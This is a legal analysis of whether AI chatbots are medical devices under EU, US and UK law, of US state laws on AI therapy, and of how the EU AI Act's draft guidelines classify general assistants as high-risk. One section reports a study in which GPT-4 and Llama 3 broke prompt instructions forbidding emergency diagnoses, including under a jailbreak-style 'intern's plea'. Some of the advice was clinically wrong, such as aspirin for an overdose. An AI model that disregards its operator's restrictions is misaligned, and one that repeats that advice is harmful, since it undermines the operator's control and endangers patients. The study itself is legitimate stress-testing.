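In EU law, a chatbot becomes a medical device when its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosing disease. Discussing symptoms is not enough. American law also starts from the maker's intention, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can infer that intention from the product's design and from what the maker knows about its customers. American law is therefore stricter on paper, although the FDA has so far not regulated general chatbots.

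### Brain recordings, prescriptions and wristbands

The EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) covers software that its manufacturer intends for certain medical purposes, such as diagnosing, monitoring, predicting or treating disease. As under the AI Act, the manufacturer's labels, instructions and advertising are the evidence of that intention. The MDR excludes software for lifestyle and well-being, and general-purpose software even when a hospital uses it.

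In the 2012 case Brain Products, decided under the directive that preceded the MDR, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that being capable of medical use does not make a product a medical device. The case concerned ActiveTwo, a system sold by BioSemi that recorded electrical signals from the brain, heart and muscles. As Covington's *CJEU clarifies medical device borderline* (2012) recounts, researchers used it to study cognition, and BioSemi said on its website that it was not for diagnosing or treating disease. The Court rejected a competitor's argument that ActiveTwo needed certification because doctors could use it for diagnosis.

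BioSemi's disclaimer was also believable because the people tested were healthy volunteers. Covington points out that the ruling does not settle what happens if a company sells such a product to a clinic for medical use despite the label. The Advocate General, who advises the Court, thought that a product whose nature shows it is solely for medical use would be a medical device whatever its maker wrote. That exception would not cover a general assistant, because it has many non-medical uses.

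CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017* (2017), the Snitem case, held that a program was a medical device because it used a patient's data to check the drugs a doctor was considering prescribing for dangerous interactions and excessive doses. Software that only stores, transmits or looks up medical data, as a digital library does, is not a medical device.

The same distinction applies to chatbots. A chatbot works much like a library when it explains what causes thirst, but its analysis resembles that of the prescribing software when it considers a particular user's thirst, weight loss and age. However, the Court also required the manufacturer's purpose to be specifically medical, so giving a personal answer still does not make a general assistant a device.

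Under Snitem, only the medical modules of a larger program need the CE mark, and the manufacturer must identify where they begin and end. This works for hospital software with a separate dose calculator. A general assistant can also have a separate health section, but users can ask the same model the same question in the ordinary chat.

On 2 July 2026, the Court returned to the definition in Diagramm Halbach, a case about blank wristbands for identifying patients. The manufacturer's brochure discussed medication errors and patient safety. According to Osborne Clarke's *CJEU judgment redraws the perimeter of EU medical device rules* (2026), the Court held that promotional statements are decisive only if they describe how people are to use the product. The product must also be objectively capable of a medical function. The wristbands met neither condition, since a name badge would identify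 a patient just as well.

Sidley's *Is my product a medical device?* applies the ruling to AI. A tool that transcribes a consultation may be administrative, while one that ranks possible diagnoses or recommends treatment is more likely to be a device. But both conditions must be met, so a tool that can rank diagnoses must still have a medical purpose to be a device.

Osborne Clarke adds that a company can't take a product out of the MDR's scope just by removing medical language. This principle makes sense for an app that no longer advertises diabetes detection but still displays a diabetes risk score, because the purpose will still be clear from its instructions. It is harder to apply to a general assistant, whose remaining instructions may not mention disease.

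### From medical device to high-risk AI

A chatbot that is a medical device is high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act only if a notified body must also assess it. Notified bodies are outside organisations that check products before sale. Taylor Wessing's *When is a medical device including AI subject to the AI Act?* notes that this route covers software that is itself the device. Rule 11 of the MDR puts software that supplies information for diagnostic or treatment decisions in risk class IIa or higher, and devices in those classes need a notified body's assessment. A chatbot sold to diagnose illness would therefore normally be a high-risk AI system as well as a device.

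A medical purpose doesn't have to be a product's only purpose, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI therapy under the EU AI Act* points out. An assistant sold for both poetry and diagnosis could be a device. The guide also says that managing depression, which is medical, is hard to separate from supporting well-being, which is not. Products for either purpose might contain mood questionnaires, exercises and videos. *AI Robotics in Healthcare*, an article on the overlap between the MDR and the AI Act, finds it problematic that no other special EU regulation protects users of wellness apps.

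The link between the two laws may soon weaken. In December 2025, the Commission proposed a reform of the MDR that would also amend the AI Act. The Petrie-Flom Center (2026), a health law centre at Harvard, explains that AI medical devices would stay within the AI Act's scope but would no longer have to meet its high-risk requirements. The Commission could still adopt specific rules for them later.

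The legislators rejected this change when they negotiated the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, their agreement of 7 May 2026 kept medical devices fully within the AI Act. But the proposal to reform the MDR was still pending, and Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) expected legislators to settle how the two laws fit together mainly through that proposal.

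The European Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026. Its version largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, warned the same day that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could put patients at risk. Its members would carry out many of those checks, so it has a commercial interest in keeping them. The full Parliament and the member states must still agree on the reform before it becomes law.

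If the exemption is adopted, a diagnostic chatbot will still need approval as a medical device, but its device status will no longer trigger the AI Act's high-risk duties. The exemption won't affect chatbots that fall outside the Medical Device Regulation (MDR).

### Intention in American and British law

The American definition of a medical device also depends on intended use, but the FDA can consider a broader range of evidence of intent. A federal regulation, 21 CFR 801.4, defines intended use as the objective intent of those responsible for a product's labelling. The FDA can infer that intent from their statements, the product's design or the circumstances of its distribution. It can also consider the company's knowledge that people use the product for something the company never advertised.

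If the FDA has already authorised a device, the regulation does not treat the company as intending an unapproved use merely because it knows that doctors use the device that way. A general assistant has no such authorisation, so this rule does not protect its provider.

Since 2016, a statute has exempted some software that helps health professionals make decisions. The software must meet all four conditions:

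- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or a treatment guideline.
- It supports a professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- The professional can review the basis for its recommendations and does not have to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA used to treat software that gave one specific recommendation as outside the exemption. In guidance published in January 2026, it said it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the exemption's other conditions.

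The exemption covers only software for professionals, so an assistant that advises patients can't rely on it. But the FDA has a policy of not enforcing the device rules against certain low-risk consumer software. One of its examples is a program that goes through a checklist of symptoms, lists possible conditions and advises the user when to see a doctor. That is close to what a general assistant does when someone asks about a symptom. The policy gives providers less certainty than an exemption in the statute, because the FDA can change it without new legislation.

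The British regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), takes an approach closer to the EU's. In a 2023 blog post, it said that a language model is likely to be a device if a company develops, adapts or advertises it for medical purposes. A general model whose developer makes no medical claims is unlikely to be one. In 2025, the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

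### When the prompt rules out medical advice

Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024), in *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, tested whether instructions could keep a general model within the limits of the American exemption. They used the May 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Llama 3. In the opening prompt, they told the model that it was a decision support tool in a doctor's office, that the FDA had not authorised it, and that it should support health professionals without replacing or directing their judgement. They added that a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction would break these rules, especially in a time-critical emergency.

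Each model then received three requests in order:

1. The first asked for advice on preventive care for a hypothetical patient.
2. The second described an emergency. Depending on the medical speciality, this was a cardiac arrest, sepsis, a severe allergic reaction, a stroke or an opioid overdose.
3. The third was a plea from a user who wrote, "I am just an intern and I don't know what to do".

The researchers repeated the requests five times in each of five specialities, so each model gave 25 responses to each request. They counted a response as device-like if it gave a specific diagnosis or treatment recommendation for the emergency.

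| Request | GPT-4, device-like responses | Llama 3, device-like responses |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% of final responses |
| Emergency | 100% | 52% |
| Intern's plea | 80% | 36% |

Llama 3's final responses on preventive care contained no device-like advice, but in one of five family medicine runs and three of five psychiatry runs, it began to give such advice, then replaced the text with a refusal. A filter may have caught the advice after the model wrote it.

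The researchers meant the intern's plea as a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's restrictions. The plain request produced more device-like responses than the plea did, so the models broke their instructions even without a jailbreak.

Weissman and colleagues write that all the recommendations were clinically appropriate. This is hard to accept because their table of selected answers shows Llama 3 recommending aspirin for a severe allergic reaction, a stroke and an opioid overdose. Aspirin treats neither an allergic reaction nor an overdose, and doctors normally scan a stroke patient before giving aspirin because it could worsen a bleed.

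Other answers recommended what any bystander should do, such as calling an ambulance or giving naloxone for an overdose. Following the prompt strictly would have meant withholding this advice during an emergency. The experiment shows that the model didn't reliably follow the prompt, but it doesn't show that perfect obedience would have been safer.

In an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Weissman said that the models gave device-like support even when the prompt included several examples of acceptable responses. The study appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in March 2025. Both models are now long out of date, and current ones may follow such instructions more closely.

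A device-like answer does not by itself make a model a medical device, because the legal test is what the provider intends. In the United States, however, the provider's knowledge is also evidence of its intent. A provider that knows its model gives such answers despite the instructions will find it harder to argue that it never intended medical use.

### Health features that disclaim diagnosis

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, but not in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. Users can upload their health records, and OpenAI says the product can help them understand test results, prepare for appointments and explore wellness strategies. OpenAI describes it as "designed to support, not replace, medical care" and states that it is not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

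Anthropic announced similar features for Claude the same month. Users in the United States could connect their health records, and Claude could summarise their medical history, explain test results and suggest questions for a doctor. Both companies describe their features as helping people understand medical information and avoid claiming to diagnose anyone.

*Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), a Petrie-Flom Center article by Quincy Martin and Alex Peile, argues that OpenAI's disclaimer does not protect the company. The FDA can look beyond advertising to a product's design and actual use. OpenAI knows that users ask about their health, and Martin and Peile argue that failing to stop people from seeking a diagnosis is a deliberate design choice.

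Their argument is strong for a product with "Health" in its name that reads medical records. It is too broad if it applies to any product that fails to prevent medical use, because it would then cover search engines, which don't stop people from looking up a rash. A provider's knowledge of how people use its product is better evidence of intended purpose when the provider has also built a feature for that use, such as a way to upload blood tests.

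An EU regulator would have to start with the provider's statements. A promise to explain a user's own test results describes the use of the product, unlike the general safety statistics in the wristband brochure. Interpreting those results is also close to what made the prescribing software in Snitem a device. But explaining what a doctor has already found is not necessarily diagnosis. If the feature also tells users which disease their results suggest, the disclaimer will be much less convincing than BioSemi's was.

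### What users get from medical advice

A model can do well on medical cases without helping the person who uses it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what they would do about it. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

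The models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. People working with the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. Neither result was better than the control group's. Users often left out important details and did not always recognise the best suggestion among several.

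The participants were not ill, and someone with a real pain might describe it more carefully. Newer models may also ask better questions. Still, the experiment shows that a regulator can't judge a medical chatbot by its exam results alone, because the user's part in the conversation also affects the outcome.

Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health on written cases for which doctors had agreed on the correct urgency. In 52% of the emergencies, it recommended less urgent care than needed. It handled classic emergencies such as stroke correctly, but it advised some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to see a doctor within a day or two. The cases were difficult and written for the test, so 52% is not its error rate in ordinary use.

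The benefit to professionals is clearer. Korom and colleagues (2025) studied 39,849 patient visits at clinics run by Penda Health in Kenya. With a GPT-4o-based tool that checked their work and warned them of possible mistakes, clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI helped run the study. The result somewhat supports the American distinction between advising professionals and advising patients, because a clinician can recognise and reject a bad suggestion.

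### Illness in ordinary language

A model can infer something about a person's health from text that doesn't list symptoms. In *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records* (2018), Eichstaedt and colleagues compared the Facebook posts of 683 hospital patients with their medical records. Their statistical model used only posts from before the first recorded diagnosis of depression. It reached an AUC of 0.69, meaning it had a 69% chance of scoring a randomly chosen patient with depression higher than one without, compared with 50% for guessing. According to the researchers, the model was about as accurate as common screening questionnaires. Its score is still far from a diagnosis.

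Merchant and colleagues (2019) extended the approach to 21 types of condition in 999 patients. The posts predicted every type better than chance, and predicted ten of them, including diabetes, better than the patient's age, sex and race did. Patients who used religious words such as "God" and "pray" most often were about 15 times as likely to have diabetes as those who used them least.

Religious language does not cause diabetes, so the words probably reflect other differences between the patients. A doctor would have a reason to order a test after learning that someone was thirsty, but not after learning that they prayed. These models were also trained for the purpose, unlike the general model that Wang and colleagues tested on simulated chats.

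Under the MDR, an app sold to detect depression from a user's posts would have a medical purpose even if it included no questions about symptoms, but a general assistant that inferred depression while editing the same posts would not. A user who wanted only editing may be less prepared for that inference than one who describes a symptom and expects a response about their health.

### Should chatbots need approval?

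Gilbert and colleagues argued for device approval in *Large language model AI chatbots require approval as medical devices* (2023). They objected that chatbots gave medical advice without adequate validation, transparency or oversight, and that developers had not shown them to be safe. *A future role for health applications of large language models*, a later paper from the same group, concludes that regulators need to enforce safety standards. It identifies variable output, poor explainability and invented facts as obstacles to approving these applications.

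Approval would require a provider to test its product with its intended users and to monitor what goes wrong afterwards. Bean and colleagues' results suggest that such testing would reveal problems that ordinary benchmarks miss. A company that profits from health questions is also better placed to pay for these tests than its users are to check each answer.

The opposing view is that general health information should stay outside device law, as it does in books and search engines. Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, took this position when he announced the January 2026 guidance, saying that companies should be able to provide information without FDA regulation. If chatbots needed approval to answer any health question, providers could refuse to answer them all, including those from people who can't easily see a doctor.

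A general model also fits poorly into the approval process. A device normally has a defined purpose, and its maker assesses the risks of that purpose. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* describes how a model's general capabilities conflict with this method even after a provider adapts the model to one medical task. If the model had no defined task, the provider would have to consider every illness and every way of asking about it. Weissman and colleagues suggest a new kind of authorisation for generalised decision support, but acknowledge that nobody knows how best to assess it.

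In the Penn LDI interview, Weissman distinguished general questions, such as what pneumonia is, from questions about how to treat a particular person's pneumonia now. This distinction is a better starting point than treating all health conversations alike, and it resembles the one in Snitem. But users often move from one kind of question to the other in the same chat. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* observes that people increasingly use general models for health decisions even though the providers tell them not to.

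The case for requiring approval is therefore strongest for features that providers build around a person's medical records, because the provider knows what such a feature is for and can test it. Requiring approval for the whole assistant would protect more people, since many health questions arise in ordinary chats, but regulators do not yet have a workable method for approving a whole assistant.

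### Three American tests for AI therapy

In 2025, Illinois, Nevada and Utah each passed a law on AI and mental health that relies less on the maker's stated purpose.

| State | What brings a chatbot within the law | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada | Its provider claims or implies that it can provide professional mental health care, or programs it specifically to do so | The provider may not make the claim or offer the system |
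| Illinois | It provides therapy, meaning services to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental health | Only a licensed professional may provide the service |
| Utah | It holds conversations like those with a therapist, and its supplier says, or a reasonable person would believe, that it can provide therapy or help manage a mental health condition | The supplier must disclose that it is AI and follow limits on advertising and the use of data |

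Nevada's law is closest to the purpose test. It probably does not cover a provider that makes no claims about therapy and has not specifically programmed its assistant to provide it. But the law also covers what a provider "implies", so a provider could break it by giving a chatbot a therapist's title without promising any treatment.

Illinois law depends mainly on the service provided, so a disclaimer offers less protection. Its reference to improving someone's mental health, if read literally, could cover a kind conversation about a bad day. The law exempts self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy, but it is unclear whether this covers an assistant that writes a personal reply. The law also forbids licensed therapists from letting AI detect their clients' emotions or mental states. This rule covers typed messages because, unlike the EU's definition of emotion recognition,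 it does not require biometric data.

Utah's test also considers how users see the product. A supplier can't avoid the law simply by calling its product a wellness companion if a reasonable person would take it for a therapist. This handles misleading labels better than Nevada's test and covers fewer ordinary conversations than Illinois's. Its weakness is that reasonable beliefs about a product can change even if the product doesn't. As more people rely on general assistants for support, it may become reasonable to believe that an assistant can help manage anxiety. Suppliers would then have to monitor what the public believes about assistants as well as their own advertising.

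### A suggestion to test for diabetes

The assistant gave the user who mentioned being constantly thirsty a personal suggestion about a specific disease. It is still probably not a medical device in the EU or the UK if its provider sells it for everyday help and makes no medical claims. Under Brain Products, the ability to recognise diabetes is not enough, and Snitem requires a specifically medical purpose. If the assistant is not a medical device, it is not high-risk under Article 6(1) either.

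An assistant becomes a medical device if its provider advertises that it can work out what is causing a user's symptoms, because it then has both a medical purpose and a medical function. Rule 11 would probably require a notified body to assess it, and the AI Act's high-risk duties would apply from August 2028 unless the MDR reform removes them. An assistant that reads blood sugar results from uploaded records is harder to classify. Its status would depend on whether the provider promises to explain the results or to say what disease they suggest.

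In the United States, the professional exemption doesn't apply because the user is a patient. The FDA could treat the assistant's design and its provider's knowledge as evidence of a medical purpose, but the agency's policy on symptom checkers suggests that it wouldn't take action in this case. The three state laws don't apply because diabetes is not a mental health condition.

Recommending a blood test is also a fairly safe response to thirst, since the test can show that the suspicion was wrong. It is more dangerous for the assistant to blame the weather, or to suggest an appointment next week when the user is already vomiting and confused and needs an ambulance. Device law would require the provider of a diagnostic app to look for such failures before selling it, but places no such duty on the provider of an everyday assistant, even if far more people ask that assistant the same question.

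## Is a general assistant high-risk if its provider rules nothing out?

On a plain reading of Article 3(12), an assistant sold for everyday help stays outside Annex III if its provider never mentions lending or emotions. EU governments proposed the opposite rule in 2022, and paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft high-risk guidelines would restore much of that rule.

### The default that the Council proposed

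The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its version of the AI Act on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Article 4b of that text applied the high-risk requirements to any general-purpose system that people might use as a high-risk system or as part of one. The Commission was to adapt the requirements to such systems before they took effect.

Under Article 4c, a provider could avoid these duties by explicitly excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions or accompanying information. It had to do so in good faith, and the exclusion did not count if the provider had sufficient reason to think people might misuse the system. A provider that learned of misuse had to take proportionate steps to prevent more of it.

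The good-faith condition could have made the exception useless, because anyone selling a model that can do almost anything knows that some customers will put it to a high-risk use. In *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* (2023), Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer similarly objected that nearly every such model would count as high-risk, and that providers would have to manage the risks of countless uses they had never planned. They wanted the duties to apply to specific high-risk applications instead.

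The legislators dropped both articles. As the European Parliament timeline records, the Council and Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose models, but that chapter doesn't classify the systems that companies build on them. The Act's few provisions on general-purpose systems include recital 85, the rules on changed purpose in Article 25, and Article 75(2). As adopted in 2024, Article 75(2) requires national authorities to work with the AI Office when they suspect that a general-purpose system breaks the Act's requirements, if deployers can use that system directly for at least one high-risk purpose. No provision settles how to treat a system whose provider neither promotes nor excludes high-risk uses.

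### Paragraph 12, clause by clause

Paragraph 12 starts with the provider's documents. The European Commission adds contracts, terms of service and usage policies to the documents listed in Article 3(12). Up to this point, the test depends on what the provider has written.

A system is high-risk if its provider's documents present it as suitable for almost any context or function and do not consistently restrict it or rule out high-risk uses. A provider can avoid classification on this ground by describing a narrow product, even without listing exclusions, or by properly excluding high-risk uses of a broad one.

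If the provider of a broad product doesn't rule out high-risk uses, under paragraph 12 the product's purpose "will be deemed to also encompass" them. Article 3(12), by contrast, refers to the use that the provider has specified, which suggests that a use no document mentions isn't part of the purpose. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) describes paragraph 12 as effectively a presumption. The presumption is strong because the provider can rebut it only with a consistent exclusion or limit. Internal emails proving that nobody at the company had considered lending would apparently make no difference.

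The European Commission adds that a broadly presented system will be high-risk "in particular" where high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given its functionalities and capabilities. The provider's intended purpose therefore depends partly on what the model can do. An assistant that accepts only text cannot recognise emotions from a voice, so the presumption shouldn't extend to that use. Adding audio input later may change the product's intended purpose, even if the provider leaves the documentation unchanged.

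The words "in particular" leave it unclear whether feasibility is a condition or just describes the most obvious cases. It works better as a condition, since it would be strange to treat a provider as intending something its product can't do.

The reference to foreseeable uses is also awkward, because the Act already has a term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for foreseeable uses that the provider didn't intend. Paragraph 10 of the draft repeats that such misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose. Suppose a landlord pastes an applicant's bank statement into an assistant, which any provider could foresee. If the provider has excluded tenant screening, the landlord is misusing the product, but if it has excluded nothing, the landlord is using the product as intended. The two definitions don't contradict each other, but which one applies now depends on whether the provider excluded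 the use, regardless of what it had in mind.

Under paragraph 12, banning a use in the terms of service is not enough to exclude it if the provider's marketing or examples in effect promote it. American regulators made a similar allegation against an app seller, that it advertised a use it had disclaimed. The provider must describe any limits clearly, concretely and coherently in all its materials.

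All of this concerns what the provider writes. Paragraph 12 does not require the provider to make its model refuse the excluded requests, so a provider could formally satisfy it even if its assistant still answers them.

| | Council's 2022 text | Paragraph 12 of the 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| When a general system is covered | People may use it for a high-risk purpose | The provider presents it broadly and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses |
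| How the provider avoids the duties | Explicit exclusion of all high-risk uses | Clear limits or exclusions in all materials |
| What defeats an exclusion | Sufficient reason to expect misuse | Marketing or examples that promote the use |
| Misuse discovered later | Provider must take steps to prevent more | Not addressed |
| Legal status | Dropped before adoption | Non-binding draft |

Paragraph 12 is therefore more lenient than the 2022 text on a provider that knows its customers ignore an exclusion, and stricter on one whose own sales staff ignore it.

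Opponents have a good argument, because the legislators considered a rule that presumed general systems to be high-risk and left it out, and the Commission can't restore it through guidelines. The Commission acknowledges that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But Article 75(2) would make little sense if a general-purpose system could never be high-risk as sold. A court could reconcile the two by treating the provider's silence as one piece of evidence. Silence would count for a lot if the provider sells to banks and employers, and for much less if it sells to people who want help with homework and recipes, but paragraph 12 doesn't make that distinction.

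The Commission planned to adopt final guidelines by the end of 2026 but had not published them by 5 December, so the May wording still stands. Other parts of the high-risk regime are also unfinished. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported on 24 November that the Commission was taking comments until 15 January 2027 on a template for the fundamental rights assessment that some deployers must complete.

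### Does this abolish the general-purpose system?

The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association for companies that sell software to businesses, told the Commission in *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026) that paragraph 12 and two related paragraphs "effectively eliminate" the category of general-purpose systems. BSA would keep a system out of the high-risk class if its provider clearly presents it as general and as not specifically designed for high-risk uses. It also asked for examples of contract terms that would count as a consistent limit.

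The European Commission's draft requires providers to classify a system before it goes on sale, whether or not anyone is using it yet. BSA also argues that a general-purpose system can't meet the criteria for high-risk classification at that point, and that a customer later puts it to a high-risk use.

The Act defines a general-purpose system by its ability to serve a variety of purposes, and a high-risk system can have that ability too, so the claim that the category would disappear is exaggerated. But it would no longer be safe to assume that a general product is outside the high-risk class unless someone changes it. BSA's point about the burden is stronger, because a provider that excluded nothing could face duties for lending, recruitment, exam grading, public benefits and visa applications at once, and few companies could test one assistant properly for all of them.

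In *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, Abel Dantas accuses the industry of misrepresenting paragraph 12 as making every capable model high-risk. He points out that a provider can avoid the classification by genuinely limiting or excluding the high-risk uses. Dantas represents a Portuguese technology cooperative on the AI Act Advisory Forum, whose roughly 180 members, including OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic, give the Commission technical advice.

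Dantas sees three honest choices for a provider, which can meet the high-risk requirements for only the high-risk parts of its system, treat the whole system as high-risk, or build a version that blocks high-risk uses. He rejects the claim that providers cannot constrain their models, since OpenAI has already trained ChatGPT to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions.

He is right about the wording of paragraph 12, but he wants more than it requires, because blocking a use means changing the product as well as the documents. The comparison with bombs is less helpful for lending because a request for bomb-making instructions is usually easy to recognise, whereas "can this person afford €900 a month?" may come from a landlord, a worried parent or the applicant.

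Small developers are less hostile. ACT, a trade association for small app companies, accepts in its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026) that providers should clearly limit a system's purpose in all their materials. It wants confirmation that a narrow product won't become high-risk because of what the general model it is built on could theoretically do. Paragraph 12 probably protects such products already. A recipe app that runs on a powerful language model isn't presented as broadly applicable, so its provider shouldn't have to state that the app is not for scoring borrowers.

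Natali Helberger and Nicholas Diakopoulos argued in *ChatGPT and the AI Act* (2023) that the Act's classification does not suit generative systems, because it depends on a specific context and conditions of use, and nobody builds these systems with those in mind. They said such systems need their own category and duties. The legislators later did something like this for models but not for the assistants built on them. Paragraph 12 is an attempt to fit those assistants into a classification designed for single-purpose products.

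### Can one prompt change a system's purpose?

Paragraph 12 also affects who is responsible when a customer puts an assistant to a high-risk use. Under Article 25(1), a customer can become the provider of a high-risk system by putting its own name on one, substantially modifying one, or changing the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Only the last of these, in Article 25(1)(c), concerns a system that was not high-risk before.

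That condition has the odd effect that a provider can move its duties to a customer with a few consistent sentences excluding a use in its documents. Suppose a bank uses a general assistant to score loan applicants. If the provider had excluded lending, the assistant was not high-risk, so the bank has changed its purpose and takes on the provider's duties. If the provider had excluded nothing, paragraph 12 makes the assistant high-risk from the day it went on sale. The bank then has not changed the assistant's purpose, so it remains a deployer and the provider keeps the heavier duties.

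Article 25(1)(c) is less clear if the provider should have classified its assistant as high-risk but didn't. It covers a system that "has not been classified as high-risk", which could refer to the provider's decision or to the correct legal classification. If it refers to the provider's decision, the bank could take on the duties because of the provider's mistake.

BSA prefers a simpler rule, under which a customer who puts a general-purpose system to any high-risk use changes its purpose and is always responsible. It argues that providers may be unable to control or even see such uses. DLA Piper goes further, stating that the user, not the general-purpose AI provider, defines the intended purpose. That is hard to reconcile with Article 3(12), which refers only to what the provider intends and what its own material specifies.

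BSA's rule puts responsibility on the company that knows what the system is being used for, but that company may be unable to meet the duties. A bank, for example, can't describe how another company trained the model it uses. If the original provider clearly ruled out conversion into a high-risk system, it doesn't have to hand over the documentation the bank would need. The bank's realistic choices are then to negotiate for the information or stop using the model for that purpose.

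On BSA's reading, a single prompt would be enough to change the assistant's purpose. The landlord who pastes in one bank statement would become the provider of a high-risk system and would need a risk management system, technical documentation and a conformity assessment before getting an answer. It seems unlikely that the legislators meant this.

Read literally, the definition of intended purpose leads to the opposite extreme, where no prompt could ever change the purpose because a prompt is not an instruction manual, an advertisement or technical documentation. But a bank that uses an assistant internally may never write any of those documents, even if it scores every applicant with it. This reading would therefore give very little effect to Article 25's inclusion of deployers among those who can change a system's purpose.

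A more workable test would be whether the customer has made a lasting decision about what the system is for. Good evidence would be a policy that staff must use the assistant on every application, a saved instruction containing the bank's scoring criteria, or a connection to its applications database. One question from a curious employee would not be enough. A landlord who screens every applicant with the same saved prompt is a less clear case, but would probably meet the test.

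The Commission hasn't adopted this test or any other. In a footnote to its draft, it announces separate guidelines on Article 25, with more detail on when each of the three routes applies. According to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance*, the digital rights group CDT Europe noted that a general-purpose model can become high-risk when someone deploys it, even if the original provider did not intend that use. The group asked the Commission to specify when deployers become responsible as providers. CDT Europe now has some influence over the outcome. Uuk reports that on 16 November the Advisory Forum elected CDT Europe's deputy director, Laura Lázaro Cabrera, as one of two co-chairs.

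ACT asked for the same clarification but had the opposite worry, that ordinary configuration or fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own examples) could unexpectedly turn a small company into a provider. That worry is fair for a shop that fine-tunes an assistant to match its writing style. But a lender that fine-tunes one on its past loan decisions has plainly given it a new purpose, even though the technique is the same.

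### Minor tasks and profiling

A provider whose system does fall under Annex III may still be able to use the exemption in Article 6(3). The exemption doesn't apply to products that are high-risk under Article 6(1), so it can't help the maker of a diagnostic chatbot. The European Commission explains that the provider must intend the system for at least one of four kinds of task:

- A narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for.
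- Improving the result of work that a person has already completed, such as polishing a drafted text.
- Detecting patterns in past decisions or departures from them, such as inconsistencies in a teacher's grading.
- Preparing for an assessment, for example by giving an official the legal provisions relevant to a decision.

The Commission interprets all four narrowly. A system that files visa documents into fixed folders can qualify, but one that labels them "useful" or "less useful" cannot, because the label is a value judgement. A system that checks a person's decision and proposes a substantially different one does not count as improving that decision. The provider assesses its own system and, according to DLA Piper, must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database.

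People disagree about how to classify a system that meets one of the conditions but still influences the decision. The European Commission writes that no separate risk assessment is necessary, but also that the conditions must be read in light of the rule that the system should not materially influence the outcome. CADE reports that CDT Europe wants every system with material influence to stay high-risk. CDT Europe also objects to examples that seem to treat human oversight as grounds for exemption, because people often rely too heavily on a machine's suggestion. BSA wants objective thresholds that would exempt standard tools such as document summarisers.

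BSA's example shows why a threshold is hard to set. Someone who asks an assistant to summarise an applicant's bank statement isn't asking for an opinion, but a summary that leaves out the applicant's regular savings or opens with a single missed payment may influence a loan officer as much as a score would.

A general assistant can rarely qualify for the exemption, which depends on the tasks the provider intends the system to perform. A provider that offers help with everything has not limited its product to a narrow or preparatory task. A tool built on the same model could qualify if it were sold only to copy figures from payslips into a spreadsheet.

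A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. The European Commission explains that profiling requires the system's objective to be evaluating personal aspects of someone, so simply grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling. The people profiled need not be the ones the decision is about. In one of the Commission's examples, a system that checks for departures from a company's usual hiring decisions loses the exemption because it profiles the recruiters by evaluating their characteristics.

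Because the definition refers to an objective, incidental inference may fall outside it. An assistant that infers something about someone's finances while correcting the grammar in their letter has evaluated them in some sense, but nobody intended it to. Evaluating a borrower, by contrast, is profiling almost by definition, so if paragraph 12 treats an assistant as intended for credit scoring, its provider can't use Article 6(3) to avoid the duties.

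### Agents and combined systems

A provider might try to stay out of the high-risk class by dividing a regulated task into harmless steps. Suppose a letting agency uses three AI agents. One collects applicants' bank statements from emails, another adds up their income, and a third ranks the applicants. The first two steps might each qualify as a procedural task.

Paragraph 75 of the draft rules out this kind of division. If several systems have a combined purpose or joint outputs that materially influence a decision about an individual, the European Commission treats them as one system, and it expressly includes agents that coordinate through linked actions. A component that influences key aspects of the decision as part of that system loses the exemption for minor tasks. Separable parts that don't contribute to the decision are not treated as part of the system, so a fourth agent that only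 booked viewings would not be covered.

BSA objects that this treats the developer of a component as the developer of the whole high-risk system. But paragraph 75 classifies only the combination and doesn't name its provider. The natural candidate is whoever combined the parts for that purpose. BSA's concern would be justified if authorities pursued the maker of the adding-up agent because its product was the easiest part to identify.

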